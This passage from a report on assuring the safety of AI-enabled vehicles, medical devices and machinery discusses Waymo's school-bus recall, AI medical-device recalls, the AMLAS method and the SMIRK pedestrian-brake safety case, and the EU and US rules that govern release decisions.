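| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
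| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Field monitoring recorded an event within about a week of the broad release, but the repair was not finished until eight weeks after that event. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the behaviour.

Outside evidence also played a part. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its buses, had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to an email from the agency to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

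The violations continued after the fix. By late January 2026, the Austin district had documented 23 violations, Blad reports, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The August software release cannot have caused any Atlanta violations that occurred before it.

A later case had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, states that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and no crash occurred.

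The car had detected that it was uncertain and stopped in time. It would have been safe if it had stayed there, but the human fallback led it into a violation. Waymo could require stronger confirmation before a car leaves such a safe state, for example an answer from a second assistant. The failure happened in clear, dry weather and full daylight, so a method that divided situations only by weather and light would have placed it in the category where failures seem least likely.

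In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

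Counts like these also need a denominator. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses a week. Suppose the cars have 2,000 encounters a week and used to commit one violation per 1,000 encounters. By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 encounters without a violation would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. That many encounters would take a week and a half, so Waymo could have learned quickly whether the repair was working, provided someone examined every encounter.

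Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass stopped buses. That comparison is relevant to overall risk, but a school-bus driver knows that children walk out from in front of the bus, where they are hidden from approaching cars. Even a passing car that detects every visible child may not have enough distance to stop.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

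Medical devices have a longer public record. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised up to November 2024. Many such devices analyse images or signals without controlling an actuator, but their errors can still lead to wrong treatment. The American Hospital Association's summary, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, reports that 60 of the 950 devices (6%) were associated with 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function.

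About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation. This suggests many problems were present from the start and testing had missed them. But the figure also depends on the age of the devices. Devices authorised in mid-2024 had little time to be recalled after their first year, so a collection with many new devices will contain a large share of early recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) also plots the share of devices without a recall over time, which handles differences in age better.

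The study found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai, whom MedTech Dive names as the lead author, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. This is weaker evidence that missing trials lead to recalls, since most devices on the market may not have had trials either. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

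A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, covered 903 devices and found that missing information about supporting clinical studies was associated with a higher chance of recall. Incorrect use of a device was associated with an estimated recall rate 3.3 times as high (95% interval 0.97 to 10.7), so the data are compatible with both no effect and a tenfold increase. If the effect is real, manufacturers need to monitor how nurses and patients use a device as well as how often its model is right.

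Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety. A manufacturer that monitors its devices closely will find more faults, and may issue more recalls, than one that does not. The number of recalls also depends on how researchers count them, because one fault can lead to several recalls and affect several devices.

### Missing reports and faulty repairs

People can report only the errors they notice. A doctor may never learn that software measured a tumour incorrectly unless someone repeats the measurement. A driver notices when an automatic brake stops the car for a shadow, but not when it fails to detect a pedestrian whom the driver has already seen. User reports therefore contain too many false alarms relative to misses, and a maker that relied on them might raise the threshold for braking and cause the brake to miss more pedestrians.

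The number of reports can also stay steady while a problem grows. The brake makes 250 needless stops a year. If drivers report 1 in 20 of them, the maker receives about 12 reports. If an update doubles the stops to 500, but drivers have become used to them and report only 1 in 40, the maker still receives about 12.

Automatic recording avoids this particular problem, and comparing the records with an independent source can reveal gaps in them. Suppose Waymo's logs contained 30 school-bus violations in a district, the bus cameras recorded 20, and 15 were in both sets of records. The formula used for two hazard lists would give 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 violations, including 5 that neither source recorded. This estimate, too, is probably low.

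A repair can introduce new errors, as the change in Waymo's prediction software did. Makers often release an update to a small part of the fleet first, but this reveals only fairly common errors. If the brake's maker updates 1% of its cars, those cars would normally make one needless stop about every 21 weeks. Even if the update made these stops ten times as frequent, the maker would expect only one in the first two weeks and could easily see none.

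Running the update in shadow mode on all 100,000 cars would produce about 96 unnecessary braking commands in the same two weeks, compared with 10 from the current version, but none of the 96 would stop a car. The maker can then release the update in stages to look for errors that appear only when it controls the brakes. The maker should keep the previous version ready and decide beforehand at which indicator values it will switch back.

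## The safety case and the decision to release

Before the first sale and each update, someone has to decide whether the hazard analysis, tests and monitoring plans are together good enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so other people can check it.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true or false statement about a property of something. Evidence establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assumption is a statement that the argument needs but does not itself support with evidence. One part of the brake's safety case could look like this:

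| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The learned component misses fewer than 1 in 400 pedestrians in situations that drivers also handle badly |
| Evidence | 1,200 staged encounters without a miss |
| Argument | A component at the limit would pass such a test only 5% of the time |
| Assumption | The staged encounters are as difficult as real ones |

If the actors in the staged encounters wore bright jackets for their own protection, the assumption is false and the claim loses its support, even though the evidence is accurate and the calculation is correct.

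A compliance checklist would record only that the maker ran 1,200 encounters, but checklists are still useful because they stop people from forgetting whole topics. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for products such as self-driving cars, requires a safety case and provides a checklist of topics that the case must address. It leaves the maker to set and justify most limits, so a car could conform to UL 4600 without a buyer learning how many pedestrians it fails to detect.

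### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known method for building a safety case for a learned component comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which ends with a written argument:

| Stage | What the developers produce | Example for the brake |
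|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The safety requirements that fall to the learned component | Detect pedestrians early enough for the car to stop |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements on performance and robustness, and a check that they are the right ones | At most 1 sustained miss in 400 encounters, in all permitted lighting |
| 3. Data | Data requirements with reasons, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and a check of the result | Enough children between parked cars in each dataset |
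| 4. Training | The model, a development log and the developers' own test results | A record of why they chose this version |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development, and a log of the tests | 1,200 encounters staged by a separate team |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the component in the complete system, and a log of its known errors | Braking tests in the car, and a warning about dark coats |

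Developers return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. If verification shows that the braking system fails to detect wheelchair users, the developers may need to collect new data or write a new requirement.

Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts or regulations to supply the system's safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk. Experts can also review whether the requirements on the component would make the whole system safe. But AMLAS lists simulation as another common way to check this, so developers can follow it without any review by a domain expert such as a driving instructor.

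AMLAS covers only the learned component and explicitly assumes that the engineers have given that component the right safety requirements. The safety case for the whole machine has to support that assumption. Uber's developers could have followed all six AMLAS stages for their test car's software and still had no requirement about jaywalkers.

### A published safety case for a pedestrian brake

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the learned component of SMIRK, an automatic pedestrian brake that exists only in a simulator. The software and data are also public. When SMIRK's radar reports an object less than 4 seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A novelty detector then rejects images that look unlike the training data, and hand-written rules reject impossible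 results such as a flying pedestrian. If the image passes every check, SMIRK brakes at full force.

The novelty detector is a second network that compresses the part of the image around the object to about 3% of its size and then reconstructs it. Because it learned to do this only from the training images, it usually reconstructs familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake.

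Borg and colleagues chose an easy operational design domain for SMIRK. It drives on rural roads at up to 70 km/h in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. They judged that a driver could often brake if SMIRK missed a pedestrian but could not counteract needless braking, so they paid particular attention to false alarms.

For the data, they placed eight simulated people in 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and distance from the car. They also sent simple shapes such as cones and pyramids across the road to provoke needless braking. Three of the people appeared in the training data, two in the developers' own tests and three in the final verification, so the network had never seen the people in its final test. Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the network ran this test on 208,884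 images:

| Requirement | Network alone | With novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m: at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses: at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first three rows give shares of all images in that range, a few of which show no pedestrian. The network alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK needed the novelty detector to pass. Within 80 metres, the novelty detector reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972.

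Nearly all the additional misses involved one person. The three people in the final test were a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. At all distances, their misses were:

| Person | Network alone | With novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the misses involving the boy occurred more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. But the novelty detector added misses that were all within 50 metres, and 92% of them involved the road worker. The training data contained only people in casual or business clothes, so the detector probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. SMIRK also never re-evaluates a rejection, so one wrong rejection can prevent it from braking for the rest of an encounter.

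The published results list the worker under "male pedestrians", and the discussion of weaknesses focuses on children and partly hidden people. A road repair worker would probably have asked about work clothes before anyone trained the network.

Tests of the complete braking system did not reveal the problem. Borg and colleagues ran 25 encounters that covered every pair of conditions, and SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, including four with the road worker. The car still hit the pedestrian in two encounters that began at 20 metres or less. SMIRK also passed a further 25 runs with slightly altered speeds and distances. Even if these 50 runs had been random samples of real encounters, they would support only a claim that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of cases.

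Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they do not claim that it is safe on a real road. The simulation contained only what someone had scripted, so there were very few objects that the network could mistake for a person. All the simulated pedestrians also gave the same radar signal. Borg and colleagues expect the work on data and deployment to change most for a real car.

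Another weakness is how Borg and colleagues set the limits. They took the 93% from an example in AMLAS and then confirmed that SMIRK could reach it, instead of deriving it from a tolerable number of collisions. Even a perfect test result would therefore not show whether 93% is enough.

### Do authors of a safety case look only for support?

The main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Analysts set out to show that a system is safe, so they notice evidence that supports this and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long raised this objection and recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

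The loss of a British military aircraft supports the objection. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the most important dangers.

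SMIRK's safety case gives two different limits for its fourth requirement. The written requirement allows two or more misses in no more than 1% of five-image sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. With the novelty detector on, the measured rate was 2.3%, which meets only the looser limit. The published conclusion is that SMIRK met every requirement. One of the limits may be a mistake, but people who expect a pass have little reason to compare them.

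Defenders of safety cases usually reply that an independent assessor should examine the argument. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether a safety case is complete and its evidence genuine. But independence alone is not enough. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not done its job properly. The company that verified SMIRK had not developed the network, but it also concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

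Assessors are more likely to find flaws if finding them is their task and their fee does not depend on approval. The maker can also measure how thorough they are. Suppose it plants 15 errors, such as a wrong limit or a missing test, in a copy of the brake's safety case. An assessor who finds 12 of them has a success rate of 80%. If the assessor also finds 8 genuine errors at the same rate, there are about 10 genuine errors in total, and about 2 are still undiscovered. This estimate is too low if genuine errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

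A second reply is that authors should write down the doubts about their claims as well as the support for them. For each claim, they list reasons it could be false, then either remove each doubt with evidence or leave it open for the reader to see. For the brake, one doubt might be that the actors in the staged encounters knew a car was coming and moved more predictably than real pedestrians. The maker could answer it by comparing the actors' movements with recordings of pedestrians on the street.

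AMLAS requires a version of this in its log of known errors. SMIRK's log records that the network has trouble with partly hidden people and distant children, and that the novelty detector is unreliable at less than 10 metres. It does not list the road worker. The log helps readers judge only the errors that the authors noticed. To find others, the maker needs people with different experience, or a rule that someone must explain every large difference between groups in the results.

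The third reply is that the maker can correct a safety case when new evidence contradicts it. Lee and colleagues point out that a traditional case usually stays fixed until the next design change, while AI systems can change much more often. They propose software that updates the case after each test or design change and a registry that preserves each approved version.

This would help the brake's maker after retraining. If the new version misses one of 1,200 staged encounters, the test supports a limit of only about 1 miss in 250 encounters, and the software could mark the claim of 1 in 400 as unsupported. But the software could not detect that the actors wore bright jackets, because an automatic update replaces the evidence without revising the assumptions.

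Some of the other changes Lee and colleagues describe matter less for such machines. Their paper is mainly about general-purpose AI, whose makers discover some of its abilities only after training, and whose answers often have no agreed standard of correctness. The brake has one task, and people can usually establish whether a pedestrian was there. Its maker also controls its updates, whereas a company that builds on another firm's language model may have that model changed without notice.

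Waymo's school-bus violations continued after the repair, so they only partly support the third reply. Correcting a safety case after incidents works best for failures that are frequent and mostly harmless. If a failure kills someone once in several years, the correction comes only after a death.

None of the three replies has evidence as strong as the tests of Cooke's method for weighting experts, but the cases show that an open safety case is easier to correct. Borg and colleagues published enough detail for an outsider to find both the road worker and the conflicting limits.

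### Who decides that a residual risk is acceptable

The brake reduces collisions from 1,000 a year to 15, but it causes five of those 15. A driving instructor can help find out why those five happen, and a paramedic can describe the injuries. But neither can use their expertise to settle whether it is right to injure a few people who would otherwise have been unharmed to save many more.

Estimating a risk separately from deciding whether to accept it shows what kind of disagreement a team has. Suppose two people oppose the release. One believes that the brake will cause 50 rear-end collisions a year instead of 5, which measurements could confirm or refute. The other accepts the estimate of 5 but considers that too many. Testing cannot settle the second objection, so someone with authority has to decide. Giving the estimate and the decision to different people also protects the estimate, because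 an engineer who wants the release may otherwise give a low number to make the risk look acceptable.

Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for the level of acceptable risk: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of people who understand the setting, including domain experts and users. They also explain that learned components make decisions about acceptable risk more explicit, because society has so far let qualified drivers or doctors interpret vague limits case by case. A driver decides how slowly to pass a school, for example, but when a learned component controls the speed, its developers and domain experts must decide this during design.

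Within a company, the decision to release belongs to managers who can delay it and will answer for the result. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, makes top management responsible for the policy on acceptable risk. Recording the names of the people involved matters because it shows who judged what. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that Borg and colleagues largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which Borg and colleagues accept weakens their work.

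Regulators take part in the release decision to different degrees. The National Academies report that the US Federal Aviation Administration usually gets involved early in developing an aircraft system, while NHTSA more often does so near the end. American carmakers certify their own cars, so in practice the manufacturer decides first and the regulator can force a recall later. The National Academies committee wants to rely less on investigations after accidents, and recommends that manufacturers demonstrate sufficient safety before broad use.

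### What laws and regulators require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules. Makers of high-risk AI systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, test against limits they set in advance, control the quality of their data, and monitor the systems after sale. They must reduce the remaining risk until they can judge it acceptable. None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before the first were due to start.

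According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including safety components in road traffic management and in water and electricity supply. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. Systems in the first group that are on the market before the deadline are exempt until someone substantially modifies them. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030.

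The amended law also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude components that only improve comfort or efficiency. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts. The European Commission has yet to issue guidelines on risk management and quality management, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

The high-risk duties apply directly to automated insulin pumps. For cars and aircraft, EU law instead requires the Commission to take those duties into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules.

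Factory robots have just moved into a similar position. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, the amendment removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery to avoid overlap with the EU Machinery Regulation. A commentary on *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* adds that the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These include quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

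The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is debatable whether this covers a network that stops learning before it is sold, such as one that detects a worker's hands beside a conveyor belt.

A test result applies only to the version tested. In the United States, the FDA addresses this problem in its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, which lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. For the insulin pump, it could allow retraining on new glucose data as long as the component does not miss more dangerous lows in any age group. The manufacturer could then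 release an update without a new application once tests showed that it met this condition, but extending the pump to pregnant women would fall outside the plan.

Aviation guidance is less settled. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists or works with people, and proposed more formal guidance in November 2025. Under the concept paper, as under AMLAS, developers are expected to justify their data, training process and tests. The paper does not yet include a way to approve systems that act without human supervision.

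These texts require competent people more often than they require domain experts. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must ensure that the people overseeing them have the necessary competence, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the amendment kept this duty. For the insulin pump, that could mean training nurses to recognise a wrong dose. The duty does not oblige the manufacturer to involve a nurse in the hazard analysis or the choice of tests.

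ISO 14971 comes closest to such an obligation. It requires the people who carry out risk management to be competent and, where appropriate, to know the device and its use. A manufacturer could meet this requirement with an engineer who has worked on insulin pumps for years but has never seen a patient sleep on a sensor.
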